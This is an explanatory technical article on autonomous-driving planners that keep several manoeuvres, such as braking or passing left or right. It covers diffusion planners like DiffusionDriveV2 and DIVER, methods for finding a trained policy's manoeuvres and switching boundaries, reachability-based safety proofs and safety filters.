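| Pass with a narrow margin | 0.8 | +0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Brake early | 0.7 | −0.2 | +1 | +1 |
| Brake late | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | 0 |

When training compares all four trajectories, both braking trajectories have a negative advantage. Training then discourages even the better one, and the planner may eventually stop proposing braking. If training compares each trajectory only with others from the same anchor, it reinforces early braking over late braking and a wide margin over a narrow one, without comparing the two manoeuvres with each other.

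But this means that if every braking trajectory ended in a collision, the least bad one would still have a positive advantage. DiffusionDriveV2 therefore sets the advantage of any colliding trajectory to −1 and raises all other negative advantages to 0, as in the last column.

DiffusionDriveV2 also explores in a way that tends to preserve the manoeuvre. It multiplies the whole trajectory by two random factors, one for its length and one for its sideways movement, because adding separate noise to each position would make the path jagged. A trajectory that passes on the left will still do so as long as the sideways factor is positive.

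DiffusionDriveV2 scored 91.2 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, compared with 88.1 for DiffusionDrive. The score combines progress, comfort and time to collision, and falls sharply if the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. In a shorter training run, comparing only within each intention raised this score from 89.2 to 90.1. On a second version of the benchmark with more criteria, DiffusionDriveV2 scored 85.5.

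That last comparison measures driving scores, not the variety of trajectories. It supports the claim that the method improves driving, but doesn't directly confirm that comparing across intentions makes manoeuvres disappear. The paper's evidence on variety comes from comparing three complete systems, each of which proposed 20 trajectories per scene.

| System | Diversity of proposals | Score of the best proposal | Score for the top ten |
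|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion | 0.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | 42.3 | 93.5 | 75.3 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 30.3 | 94.9 | 84.4 |

The 20 proposals from ordinary diffusion were almost identical. Anchors made them much more varied but much less reliable. Reinforcement learning reduced that variety somewhat and restored most of the lost quality.

### Rewarding trajectories for being far apart

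DIVER includes diversity in the reward itself. It proposes six trajectories and rewards the planner for the average distance between them:

r_div = 2/(M(M−1)) · Σ ‖τᵢ − τⱼ‖

Here M is the number of trajectories, τᵢ and τⱼ are two of them, and the sum includes every pair once. Since a planner could earn this reward by scattering trajectories everywhere, DIVER also rewards keeping clear of obstacles, staying near a lane centre and keeping each new plan close to the previous one. It also pairs each proposal with a different reference trajectory during training, so the proposals don't all imitate the same one.

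Song and colleagues tested DIVER on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes. DIVER successfully completed 21.6% of the routes, compared with 16.7% for the planner on which they built it. Its average diversity score was 0.35, up from 0.21, and its success rate in emergency braking scenarios was 23.7%, up from 17.9%. On the first version of NAVSIM, DIVER scored 88.3, about the same as DiffusionDrive and below DiffusionDriveV2.

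The diversity reward accounts for at most part of the improvement. When Song and colleagues added the components in stages, the map and traffic information and the reference trajectories together accounted for about two-thirds of the gain in route success. The last stage accounted for most of the gain in emergency braking, but it added the safety and diversity rewards together.

Both papers measure diversity as the average distance between proposals divided by the average distance travelled. This doesn't count manoeuvres. Suppose one trajectory stops 20 m ahead and another reaches 40 m in the same lane. They are 20 m apart and have travelled 30 m on average, which gives a diversity of 0.67. If two trajectories each travel 40 m and pass 2 m to the left and right of an obstacle, they are 4 m apart, which gives 0.10. So a planner that brakes in many slightly different ways could score higher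 than one that can pass on either side. The diversity reward has a similar bias, because it also depends on distance alone.

### Many proposals, but one trajectory driven

The car follows only one of these trajectories. DiffusionDriveV2 and DIVER score the proposals and select the highest-scoring one, so a planner can propose braking, a pass on the left and a pass on the right, yet always choose the pass on the left in a given scene. The diversity scores measure the range of proposals, so they don't show how the car behaves.

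The unused proposals can still be useful. If the left side becomes blocked, the selector can choose braking from the next set of proposals without retraining. This works only if the planner still proposes braking in the new situation and the selector ranks it above the alternatives.

The best of DiffusionDriveV2's 20 proposals scored 94.9, but the complete system scored 91.2, which suggests that its selector often didn't choose the best one. Zou and colleagues note that a selector usually has far fewer parameters than the network that generates the trajectories, and may fail in unfamiliar situations. An alternative would be most useful in those situations.

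DIVER's reward for consistent plans makes the selector less likely to switch back and forth between proposals with similar scores, but it also slightly penalises justified changes of manoeuvre.

### Whether more manoeuvres make a car safer

The main objection to keeping several manoeuvres is that engineers have more to verify. If a car can stop, pass on the left or pass on the right, they have to check three manoeuvres and six possible switches between them, and a switch can happen at any point in an encounter. A car that can only brake is much easier to analyse.

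The argument for keeping several manoeuvres available is that no single one works in every situation. A car may be too close to an obstacle to stop but still able to steer round it. In the left-turn experiments, a known alternative also helped when other drivers didn't behave as expected. The fast policy alone succeeded in about half the cases, while the combination succeeded in all of them.

But the slow policy alone succeeded in 95.4% of cases, so most of the improvement came from using a more cautious policy rather than from having a choice. When the slow policy had no practice in taking over, having a choice was worse than always using the better-trained slow policy. An extra manoeuvre improves safety only if the car can perform it well and start it from the situations where it will be needed.

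Relying on collapse to keep a policy simple would also be risky. In Push-T, eight of the ten standard policies used one direction in every run. The other two must have used their less common direction in about 12% of runs on average. A tester who ran such a policy ten times would have a more than one-in-four chance of never seeing that direction, and could easily conclude that the policy had only one strategy.

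Separate policies are easier to verify than a diffusion planner, because engineers can test each one alone and record when the planner switches between them. With a diffusion planner, engineers first have to find out which manoeuvres the trained network can still produce. They can't infer this from its training examples or from the number of trajectories it generates.

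## How to find out which manoeuvres a trained policy uses

A tester can find a policy's manoeuvres by simulating the same encounter many times and changing one thing at a time. Counting them is harder, because the count depends on how the tester compares drives.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a car in the blocked-lane simulation has gone left in some runs and right in others. Four steps help to find the cause.

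| Step | What the tester changes | What a change of manoeuvre suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Some randomness is still uncontrolled |
| 2 | Only the policy's random draws | The policy is random |
| 3 | Only the starting position, in small steps | The policy has a switching boundary |
| 4 | Only the training seed | Training runs produce different policies |

The first step is to check that the simulator gives repeatable results. With the same network, starting state and random numbers, two runs should match exactly. They may differ if the simulator runs in real time and a busy computer delivers an action a few milliseconds late, or if a graphics processor adds numbers in a different order each time. Until the runs match, the tester can't attribute a difference between them to the policy.

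A single run is enough to show that a car switches manoeuvre during the encounter if the tester records the car's direction at every time step. For a planner, the tester could record the side on which the selected trajectory passes the obstacle. A tester who recorded only the final result, "passed left", would miss that the car first started to go right.

If the manoeuvre changes in the second step, the policy's action distribution may have several peaks, but a single bell curve can produce the same result. For example, random steering in the first half second may carry the car 3 cm to the left of a switching boundary, after which even the average action takes it further left. To tell these cases apart, the tester can draw a few thousand actions from the starting state without moving the car. Two separate groups of steering angles mean the distribution has two peaks there. If there is only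 one group, the tester should look for a boundary nearby.

In the third step, the random numbers must stay the same while the car's starting position changes. Many simulators use one random number generator for everything. If the shifted car reaches the obstacle one time step later, the simulator draws an extra number, and every later number is then used for a different purpose. Using separate generators for the policy, the sensors and the traffic prevents this.

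In the fourth step, the tester has to compare policies over a range of starts. Suppose one network switches from passing on the left to passing on the right at a start 3 cm left of the centre line, and another switches at 2 cm right of it. They pass on opposite sides from the centre line, but on the same side from 95% of starts across a 1 m range. A test from the centre line alone could not distinguish this pair from two networks that always pass on opposite sides.

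### When something other than the policy makes the difference

Sensor errors can make a vehicle's behaviour look like a random choice. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, simulated a vehicle that had to explore two areas, keep out of others and return. They ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each, with random currents and drift in the navigation system. In three runs of one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely once, stayed safe but failed its mission once, and completed the mission but broke a safety rule once. Mullins and colleagues attribute the differences to errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own position, which its path planning didn't allow for.

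A tester can check whether sensor errors are making a car's manoeuvre vary by turning off the simulated errors and repeating the run from the same start. If the manoeuvre then stays the same, the errors were probably moving the car's estimated position across a boundary where the policy switches manoeuvres.

Other road users can also cause a sudden change of manoeuvre. Suppose a simulated oncoming driver gives way only if the car is more than 30 m away. Moving the car's start by 1 cm may change whether that driver gives way, and the car may then brake instead of passing. The sudden change comes from the other driver's rule, and the policy may still be responding smoothly to what it observes.

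If a car brakes in one run and swerves in another, the tester can check whether the other vehicle caused the change by recording its movements in one run and playing them back in the next. If the car still changes manoeuvre, the cause lies in the car's own system. Playback is useful only for diagnosis, because the recorded vehicle doesn't react to the car, and the two may collide where a real driver would have avoided it.

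### What to measure

Counting the peaks in the action distribution is easiest with a mixture policy, because the tester can read the bell curves directly from the network's output. But the number of peaks may differ from the number of curves. Two equally weighted curves of the same width σ form two peaks only if their means are more than 2σ apart. With means at 2 degrees left and 2 degrees right, a width of 1 degree gives two peaks, but a width of 2.5 degrees gives one, at straight ahead.

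Longhini and colleagues point out that no simple formula gives the probability of each action under a diffusion policy. The tester therefore has to sample many actions and look for groups among them.

Some mixture policies also show what an action responds to. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Greater Transparency*, from the Hannover research centre L3S, describes one designed there by Schier, Schubert and Rosenhahn. The policy divides its observations into parts and has a separate action distribution for each. At an intersection, every nearby vehicle can have its own bell curve over steering and acceleration, so an engineer can see which vehicle the car is braking for. L3S reports that the design performs comparably to standard policies and sometimes better. The design has to be chosen before training, so it doesn't help with an existing network of another kind. The car may also need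 to brake for two vehicles, in which case two curves represent one manoeuvre.

Labelling each run by its outcome is more direct. In the blocked lane, the tester can label runs "collided", "stopped", "passed left" or "passed right", using the turning angle around the obstacle. With crossing traffic, the labels would include "passed first" and "passed second". The labelling rule also needs a time limit. If a car stops for three seconds and then pulls out to the left, its label is "stopped" if the run ends after five seconds and "passed left" if it ends after fifteen.

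The labels given to test runs determine which differences a test can detect. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) gives the example of a vehicle that has to reach a goal and then a recovery point. Scoring each as reached or not reached gives four possible outcomes. A test that scores a car only on whether it avoided a collision gives the same label to passing left, passing right and stopping.

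A tester can also measure the distance between trajectories. This is usually done by comparing positions at equal times, but that exaggerates small delays. At 20 m/s, two cars that pass an obstacle on the left half a second apart stay about 10 m apart, while two that pass it at the same moment on opposite sides, each 2 m from its centre, are only 4 m apart. Comparing sideways positions at the same point along the road avoids this problem, but it can't distinguish passing before crossing traffic from passing after it.

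Averaging trajectories can hide manoeuvres. The criterion of Lecerf and colleagues, which compares average trajectories, works when each policy has a single manoeuvre. But if a policy passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, its average trajectory runs straight through the obstacle.

### Why clustering doesn't give one answer

Clustering algorithms group similar trajectories without labels, so they may reveal behaviour that the tester didn't expect. But the number of groups depends on what the algorithm compares.

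Remman and Lekkas showed this with Mountain Car, a standard toy problem in which a car with a weak engine has to climb out of a valley. From some states it can drive straight up the right-hand hill, while from others it first has to reverse up the left-hand hill to gain momentum. They trained one policy and ran it from 100 starting states, spread evenly over the car's possible positions and speeds.

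They recorded the outputs, or activations, of the 64 neurons in the network's second-to-last layer at each time step, so each run became a path through a 64-dimensional space. Two runs follow similar paths if the network processes them similarly, even if the car is in different places.

Remman and Lekkas then used an algorithm called PaCMAP to reduce the 64 dimensions to 13. PaCMAP keeps close neighbours close and other points apart, and uses pairs at intermediate distances to preserve the overall layout. They chose 13 because principal component analysis, a simpler method, could capture about 99.9% of the variation in the data with that many dimensions, a threshold they had set by trial and error.

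Finally, the TRACLUS algorithm cut each path into segments wherever its direction changed sharply. It compared segments by the angle between them and their sideways and lengthwise distance apart, then grouped segments with enough close neighbours into clusters. Remman and Lekkas assigned the leftover segments to the nearest cluster.

Clustering the same 100 runs of the same policy gave 17 clusters in all 64 dimensions and 42 in the 13 reduced dimensions. Labelling each run by whether the car goes straight up the right-hand hill or backs up first gives only two manoeuvres. The cluster counts are higher partly because TRACLUS groups pieces of runs, so a single run may pass through several clusters.

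Remman and Lekkas preferred the 42 clusters to the 17 because several of the 17 seemed to mix different behaviours. One contained cars moving right and accelerating right, cars moving right but accelerating left, and cars moving left and accelerating left. They judged this by looking at plots, and they had also chosen PaCMAP's most important setting by eye, so their result doesn't show that 42 is the correct number.

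The clusters don't always match manoeuvres either. Two runs began in the same cluster, but one car went straight up the right-hand hill and the other backed up the left-hand hill first. Remman and Lekkas suspected that the policy was choosing badly in this region. When they made the first car accelerate to the right for its first three time steps, it arrived four steps sooner, which raised its reward from 37 to 41. In another run, forcing one step to the left raised the reward from 17 to 22.

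Clustering therefore helped to locate weak spots, although Remman and Lekkas acknowledge that someone who knew this simple task could have found them without it. For a car, it seems best to start with outcome labels, then use clustering to find differences that the labels don't capture. A cluster that contains both "stopped" and "passed left" runs may show where the two manoeuvres begin alike. If the "stopped" runs fall into two clusters, the tester can check whether the difference matters, for example to a car following behind.

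### Searching the noise of a diffusion policy

A tester can also look for a diffusion policy's manoeuvres by controlling the noise it starts from. Longhini and colleagues do this with two extra networks and leave the policy unchanged.

The first network takes a code, such as a number from 0 to 3, and outputs the noise that goes into the policy. The second takes the states that the robot visits and predicts the code. Training rewards both networks when the prediction is right, so the first learns to make each code produce recognisably different behaviour. If the policy has only one behaviour, every code produces it, and the second network can predict the code no better than chance.

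The result is an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much information the visited states carry about the code. Mutual information is 0 if they carry none, ln 2 (about 0.69) if there are two equally common behaviours that are always distinguishable, and ln 4 (about 1.39) if there are four. Longhini and colleagues tested the method on three policies trained to reach one, two or four goals in a flat, empty space, and measured 0.00, 0.58 and 1.06 respectively.

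The measure ranked the policies correctly, but taken literally, its values correspond to 1, 1.8 and 2.9 equally common behaviours. This is expected, because the method calculates a lower bound. The tester also has to provide at least as many codes as there are behaviours.

The search may find a manoeuvre that ordinary test drives would rarely show. To measure how often the policy uses that manoeuvre, the tester still has to run the policy with its usual noise, because the first network selects noise that normal random draws might rarely produce.

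Longhini and colleagues report how many behaviours a policy performs reliably, meaning with at least 80% success, and how evenly its runs are spread among them. In a simulated robot task with 24 ways to avoid the obstacles, the original policy succeeded in 94% of runs and performed 20 of the 24 reliably. Further training with four standard methods raised success to between 98% and 100%, but the resulting policies performed only one to about six reliably, a loss that a tester who measured only success would have missed.

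Measuring the spread over all runs together can be misleading when the starting states vary. A deterministic policy that passes left from the left half of the lane and right from the right half would score the same as a policy that chooses a side at random from every starting state. The tester should calculate the spread separately for each of the car's starting states.

### Finding a switching boundary by halving

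When two starting positions lead to different manoeuvres, a tester can locate the boundary between them by bisection. Suppose the car passes left from one end of a 1 m interval and right from the other. The tester then starts the car at the midpoint. If it passes left, the boundary lies between the midpoint and the end from which the car passed right, and the tester repeats the test on that half.

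Each run halves the interval, so after n runs its length is 1/2ⁿ m. Ten runs reduce it to just under 1 mm. Trying every millimetre would take about 1,000 runs.

Bisection can also help to show whether the policy really jumps, because a continuous policy can't go from passing left to passing right without stops or collisions in between. In the earlier example of a policy that steers fully at 10 cm from the centre line, the obstacle was 40 m away and the car hit it from a strip of starts 0.05 mm wide. Bisection keeps one start that leads left and one that leads right, with the whole strip between them. These two starts are 1 m apart at first and 0.06 mm apart after 14 runs, so the 15th run must start in the strip if no earlier run has. A random start from the same 1 m interval would land there about once in 20,000 runs.

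If the policy jumps, the tester can move the two starting states ever closer together without finding a collision. The tester can then compare the policy's first actions from both states. If the policy's first response jumps, the steering angles stay clearly different however close the states are, but if the policy is steep and continuous, the difference shrinks.

### Several boundaries, or a blurred one

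Bisection finds only one boundary. Suppose the car passes left from 0 to 20 cm, right from 20 to 40 cm, left again from 40 to 70 cm and right from 70 cm to 1 m. The first midpoint, at 50 cm, gives "left", so the search continues above 50 cm. It finds the boundary at 70 cm and misses those at 20 and 40 cm. If both ends of the interval give "left", the search doesn't begin, although the car may pass right or stop somewhere in between.

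The tester can first run a coarse sweep of 21 starts at 5 cm intervals, then bisect every gap in which the label changes. Narrowing each gap to less than 1 mm takes six more runs, so locating the three boundaries in this example takes 39 runs in total. The sweep will still miss a region that lies entirely between two neighbouring starts.

If the policy is random, one misleading run can send the search into the wrong half for good. If each run has a 10% chance of giving the less likely manoeuvre, all ten runs give the more likely one only 35% of the time. Taking the majority of three runs at each position raises this to 75% but takes 30 runs. In practice the search does worse, because close to the boundary both manoeuvres are almost equally likely.

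*Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) calls pairs of states on either side of a boundary inherently "flaky". Its search algorithm reruns the driving model three times on each state in a pair and keeps the pair if it qualifies at least twice. It then tests the pair ten more times and reports how often the result holds.

For a stochastic policy, estimates of the probability of passing left at several positions describe the boundary better than a single line does. The tester can then report where that probability crosses 50% and how far the car has to move for it to fall from 90% to 10%. Fixing the policy's random numbers would make the boundary sharp again, but a different set of numbers could put the boundary somewhere else.

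### Boundaries in many dimensions

A boundary across the lane usually moves when the car's speed or heading changes. Repeating a ten-run bisection for every combination of ten speeds and ten headings takes 1,000 runs. Adding three more quantities with ten values each, such as the obstacle's width, the road's grip and the distance to a following car, raises the total to a million.

Engineers who test autonomous vehicles have developed more efficient searches for what they call performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the outcome. *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2018) describes a search designed to find them with as few simulations as possible. It builds an approximate model of the results so far, then picks new scenarios in areas where nearby results differ a lot and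 few runs have taken place. A clustering algorithm then groups the outcomes, and the tester receives pairs of similar scenarios with different results.

Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley later added noise to artificial test problems. At first, this search still placed more of its runs near the boundaries than an evenly spread set did, but the advantage shrank as the boundaries blurred and disappeared once almost the whole space gave mixed results.

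Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, applied Gaussian process classification to a car approaching a traffic jam, using completed runs to estimate the probability of each outcome in untested scenarios. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) also treats the boundary as probabilistic. In simulated driving tests, its search found more separate boundary regions than random search or a standard genetic algorithm.

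*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) searches for pairs of similar inputs, one of which the system handles correctly and the other incorrectly. The algorithm gradually alters many pairs at once. It favours pairs that are similar internally but different from those already found, so that the results cover as much as possible of the boundary between correct and incorrect behaviour. Almost all the boundary roads found for a well-trained lane-keeping system were unrealistic, while many of those found for a poorly trained one could exist.

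These driving studies mostly look for the line between success and failure, so they would miss a boundary between two safe manoeuvres. Mullins's underwater work comes closer, because its outcomes include a vehicle abandoning a task and returning early. A tester could adapt such a search to the blocked lane by replacing the success score with the labels "stopped", "passed left" and "passed right". The tester would also have to interpret the boundaries differently, because a boundary between success and failure on an ordinary road points to a defect, whereas switching from braking to swerving may be justified.

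Simulation time can still limit the search. Mullins proposes training a second network to imitate the vehicle's control software and running the search on this faster copy. This is risky for a policy with several manoeuvres, because the copy may average two manoeuvres or lose one. The tester would need to run the original policy on both sides of every boundary found with the copy, and would still miss any manoeuvre the copy had lost.

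## Proving safety when the policy switches manoeuvre

A proof covers every state in a region, whereas simulation covers only the states that a tester tries. For a neural network controller, a proof usually has three steps. Software first calculates limits that the network's steering and braking can't exceed anywhere in the region. It then combines these limits with the equations of the car's motion to find every state the car could be in a moment later, and repeats this until the encounter is over. Finally, it checks that none of these states overlaps the obstacle.

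The car's reachable set is all the states it can be in at a given time. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, explain that exact reachable sets take too much computation for systems controlled by neural networks. Software therefore calculates a larger set that is certain to contain the exact one. If the larger set doesn't overlap the obstacle, the car will miss it. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the car may never reach the states in the overlap.

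### An interval that includes driving straight on

Suppose the policy in the blocked lane steers 0.2 rad (about 11 degrees) left when the car is left of the centre line, and 0.2 rad right when the car is right of it. The car is travelling at 20 m/s and the obstacle is 20 m away, too close for the car to stop. Assume that either command accelerates the car sideways at 5 m/s², its maximum at this speed. The car reaches the obstacle after 1 s, having moved 2.5 m sideways. It needs only 2 m to clear the obstacle, so both manoeuvres are safe.

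If the software analyses all starting offsets from −0.1 m to +0.1 m together, counting left as positive, the proof fails. The policy returns only −0.2 and +0.2, but the smallest interval that contains both also contains 0, which is straight ahead. The calculated sideways acceleration therefore ranges from −5 to +5 m/s², and the calculated position after 1 s ranges from −2.6 to +2.6 m, which includes the obstacle between −2 and +2 m. The real cars are all between 2.5 and 2.6 m from the centre line, on one side or the other. This is mode averaging again, but in the analysis rather than the policy.

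### What splitting the region can achieve

Cutting the region into smaller cells removes most of the problem. Suppose the policy's switching boundary is 3 mm left of the centre line, and the software divides the 20 cm region into 32 cells of 6.25 mm. The policy has a single action in 31 of them, and the proof succeeds there. The remaining cell, from 0 to 6.25 mm left of the centre line, contains the boundary, so its interval still runs from −0.2 to +0.2. Five more halvings shrink this cell to 0.2 mm, but one cell will always contain the boundary, however small the cells are.

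With more quantities, the boundary becomes a surface and passes through many cells. If the software divides offset, speed, heading and distance into 100 steps each, it has 100 million cells, and roughly a million of them lie on the boundary.

The software can still prove a boundary cell safe if it records the possible actions as a list instead of an interval. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) do this in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, for networks that choose from a fixed set of actions. If the network could choose an action at some point in a cell, their analysis assumes that it could choose that action at every point in the cell. In the 6.25 mm cell, the analysis would therefore send every car both left and right. After 0.1 s, one group of cars is 25 to 31 mm left of the centre line and the other is 19 to 25 mm right of it. Sending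 some cars the wrong way sets them back by at most 6 mm. Both groups are now clear of the boundary, so each has a single action from then on and gets past the obstacle.

This works only if the software keeps the two groups of reachable states separate. Julian and Kochenderfer store the reachable set as a list of cells, which can have a gap in the middle. A method that draws one box around all the reachable states would include the gap, where the obstacle is.

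The cells also have to be small. The car moves 2.5 cm sideways in the first 0.1 s. If a cell is wider than that, the analysis can't rule out a car that goes left, stays in the cell and then goes right. Julian and Kochenderfer point out that if the system can return to a cell from that same cell, the cell stays in every later reachable set. The two researchers keep dividing such cells until they no longer lead back to themselves.

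A continuous policy fails for a different reason. If its steering changes gradually from full right to full left over the 2 cm around the centre line, a car starting at some point in that range drives straight on. With the obstacle 20 m away, the strip of starting positions that lead to a collision is 1.4 mm wide, as calculated earlier. Once the cells are much narrower than this, some lie entirely inside the strip, and every car simulated from those cells crashes. If the policy jumps from right to left instead, every car simulated from the unproved cell gets past the obstacle. Simulating a few drives from each unproved cell can therefore help distinguish a weak proof from a dangerous policy.

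### Why steep policies loosen the bounds

A network with just two neurons can produce that gradual change:

steering = 20·max(0, y + 0.01) − 20·max(0, y − 0.01) − 0.2

Here y is the car's offset in metres. For any offset of more than 1 cm to the left, the steering is exactly +0.2. Interval arithmetic, the simplest way of bounding a network, gives a much looser result. For offsets between 5 and 10 cm, the first maximum lies between 0.06 and 0.11 and the second between 0.04 and 0.09. Because the method bounds the two maxima independently, although both depend on the same offset, it gives a steering range of −0.8 to +1.2.

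To rule out steering to the right, the software has to use cells narrower than 1 cm, even well away from the boundary. A policy that is ten times steeper has weights of 200 instead of 20 and needs cells narrower than 1 mm. Real networks have several layers, and the error can grow at each one.

Better methods track what the neurons have in common. ReluVal, which Julian and Kochenderfer used among other tools, passes formulas through the network along with numbers, so the offset in this example would cancel out. Everett and colleagues bound the network's output between two straight-line functions of the measured state. They note that simpler methods apply both extremes of control at every state, which hardly any real controller would do. They combined their bounds with splitting and reduced the excess size of the reachable sets by a factor of ten, using half the computing time of the best earlier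 method.

Straight lines are less useful for a policy that switches sides. Over offsets from −0.1 to +0.1 m, they can show that a car at the far right steers right and a car at the far left steers left. In the middle, the range between the two lines has to include steering values of both +0.2 and −0.2, so it also includes straight ahead.

### Reversals that a proof has to take seriously

Sensor errors can make the proof fail because they can cause a collision. Suppose the policy chooses a side every 0.1 s and its measured position can be wrong by up to 5 cm. A car starts 2.5 cm right of the centre line, but its sensors place it on the left, so it steers left. At the next decision, its sensors place it on the right, so it steers right, which stops its sideways motion 2.5 cm left of the line. Two similar errors bring it back to where it started. Errors of up to 5 cm can therefore keep the car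 weaving within 2.5 cm of the centre line until it hits the obstacle.

This sequence may be very unlikely, but a proof that covers all permitted errors has to include it. Smaller cells don't help, so the policy has to change, for example through Sontag's remedy of keeping to one side for a minimum time.

Julian and Kochenderfer found a similar problem in an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Every second, a network selects one of nine instructions for the pilot to climb, descend or do nothing. The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The analysis proves that no near mid-air collision can occur if the other aircraft stays at one altitude and the pilot responds immediately and within assumed limits on acceleration.

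The proof fails if the pilot may take up to three seconds to respond. Suppose the aircraft is slightly below the other one and the network outputs "descend" while the pilot is still climbing. The aircraft ends up above the other one, so the network switches to "climb" just as the pilot begins to follow the earlier instruction. This can repeat until the aircraft come too close. The proof succeeded again when Julian and Kochenderfer limited the system to one reversal, which required their analysis to track the number of reversals as part of the state.

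### Random policies and probabilities

For a random policy, a proof can cover every action that the policy might draw. A bell curve never reaches zero, so a Gaussian policy might draw any steering angle that the car permits, and a proof of this kind will usually fail close to an obstacle. Designers can cut off the tails of the distribution. If a policy uses two bell curves centred on −0.2 and +0.2 rad, each with a standard deviation of 0.02 rad and cut off at three standard deviations, it always steers at least 0.14 rad to one side. But if it draws again at every step, the proof still has to cover steering left and then right, which can take the car into the obstacle. To rule this out, the policy would have to choose a side once and remember it.

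The alternative is to prove that the probability of a collision stays below some limit. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) do this in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* for a deterministic network and an aircraft whose response is partly random. They divide the states into cells and assign a collision probability of 1 to every cell that contains a collision. For every other cell, they take each action the network could choose there and multiply the probability of each random outcome by the highest collision probability among the cells it could lead to. They add up these products for each action and keep the largest total. Repeating this calculation until the values converge gives an upper limit on the collision probability for every cell.

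For a cell on a switching boundary, this method always uses the collision limit for the worse manoeuvre. If swerving left has a collision probability of at most 0.001 and swerving right at most 0.01, the limit for the cell is 0.01. For a random policy, the analysis could instead weight the two limits by the probability of each manoeuvre. If the policy swerves left between 45% and 55% of the time everywhere in the cell, and right otherwise, the limit falls to 0.45 × 0.001 + 0.55 × 0.01, or about 0.006.

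Katz and colleagues split cells where the network's action changes and leave large cells where it doesn't. They first run the network at the corners of a cell. If it gives different actions there, the cell needs splitting, and they can skip the slower verification tool. For their full aircraft model, this stage took 11 minutes, compared with an estimated four and a half hours for a uniform grid.

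The switching boundaries turned out not to be the main difficulty. The table shows how further splitting changed the limit on the probability of a near collision in a simplified version of the problem.

| Where the software splits cells | Number of cells | Computing time | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the network's action changes | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Also where one outcome can lead to cells with very different risks | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
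| Also where the possible actions have very different risks | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

A limit of 1.0 is useless because no probability can be higher than 1. Most of the improvement came from describing the aircraft's motion more precisely. The step in the last row, which deals with switching boundaries, made little difference. Katz and colleagues suggest that the first stage may have already handled most of them.

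In the full model, the upper limit on the probability of a near collision was 0.0605, or about one in 17, for the worst starting state 40 seconds before the aircraft meet. That rate would be unacceptable, but the limit is for an unusually dangerous start, with both aircraft descending fast. The model is also pessimistic because it assumes the pilot accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

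### How large a system can be proved safe

The published proofs cover systems with only a few numbers as inputs.

| System | Size | Computing effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, Julian and Kochenderfer | 2 inputs, 341,523 cells | 73 s to bound the network with ReluVal, 16 hours with another tool | Car reaches the goal from every start |
| Aircraft with a level intruder, Julian and Kochenderfer | 3 inputs and the previous instruction, 3.65 million cells | 175 processor-hours to bound the networks | No near collision if the pilot responds as assumed |
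| Aircraft with a climbing or descending intruder, Katz and colleagues | 4 inputs and the previous instruction | About 10 days on 9 processor cores | Near-collision probability below 0.0605 |

These networks have five hidden layers of 20 to 30 neurons. Even in Mountain Car, the verification tools found an action in one cell that 100 random samples had missed. The proof covered random disturbances of up to a quarter of the engine's force, but simulations with the worst disturbance suggested that the car could cope with almost half.

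Katz and colleagues warn that in the worst case the verification effort grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so their method won't scale well to camera images, which give a network many thousands of inputs. Engineers could apply the method to a smaller network that receives the obstacle's position and the car's speed, but the proof would not show whether the cameras had measured that position correctly.

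More recent work still uses small systems. In *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026) calculate reachable sets over five seconds for a drone that moves in a vertical plane, described by six numbers, and for a cart that balances a pole, described by four. Each controller improves a short plan by a fixed number of optimisation steps rather than using a neural network, and the formulas for a single step can contain tens of thousands of terms. In a survey of the field, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) argue that the complexity that makes learned policies useful also seems to limit confidence in them. They distinguish verification from falsification, which searches for a counterexample but gives no guarantee if it finds none.

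Another approach is to train a network so that the proof will succeed. In *Verification in the Loop*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) change the controller's parameters slightly in both directions, calculate the reachable set each time, and move the parameters in the direction that keeps this set further from the unsafe region. They tested the method on a simple adaptive cruise control and an oscillator. When the controller is a neural network, the method replaces it with a polynomial plus an error margin, which suits a smooth policy better than one with a jump. In the blocked lane, this training might therefore favour a policy that always passes on the same side.

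### Proving a filter and leaving the policy unproved

Engineers can avoid analysing the network by adding a safety filter, a separate component that checks the policy's actions and replaces any that are too dangerous. The policy can then be as large, steep or random as the designer likes.

The filter has to check further ahead than the next action. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 15 m from the obstacle, cannot reach it within the next 0.1 s but can no longer avoid hitting it. The filter therefore needs the safe set, which contains the states from which some way of controlling the car avoids every collision throughout the period considered, whatever permitted disturbances occur. At 20 m/s on the centre line, the car is in this set if it is at least 17.9 m from the obstacle and has room to swerve.

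The filter allows an action only if the car will still be in the safe set afterwards. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues, 2021) applies such a filter to a car that crosses or joins traffic at an intersection where it can't see every approaching vehicle. After each action, the car must still be able either to stop at least 0.5 m before the other vehicles' path or to leave the intersection with more than 0.5 s to spare. The filter uses worst-case assumptions about other road users, for example that a hidden vehicle is just out of sight and travelling at the maximum speed.

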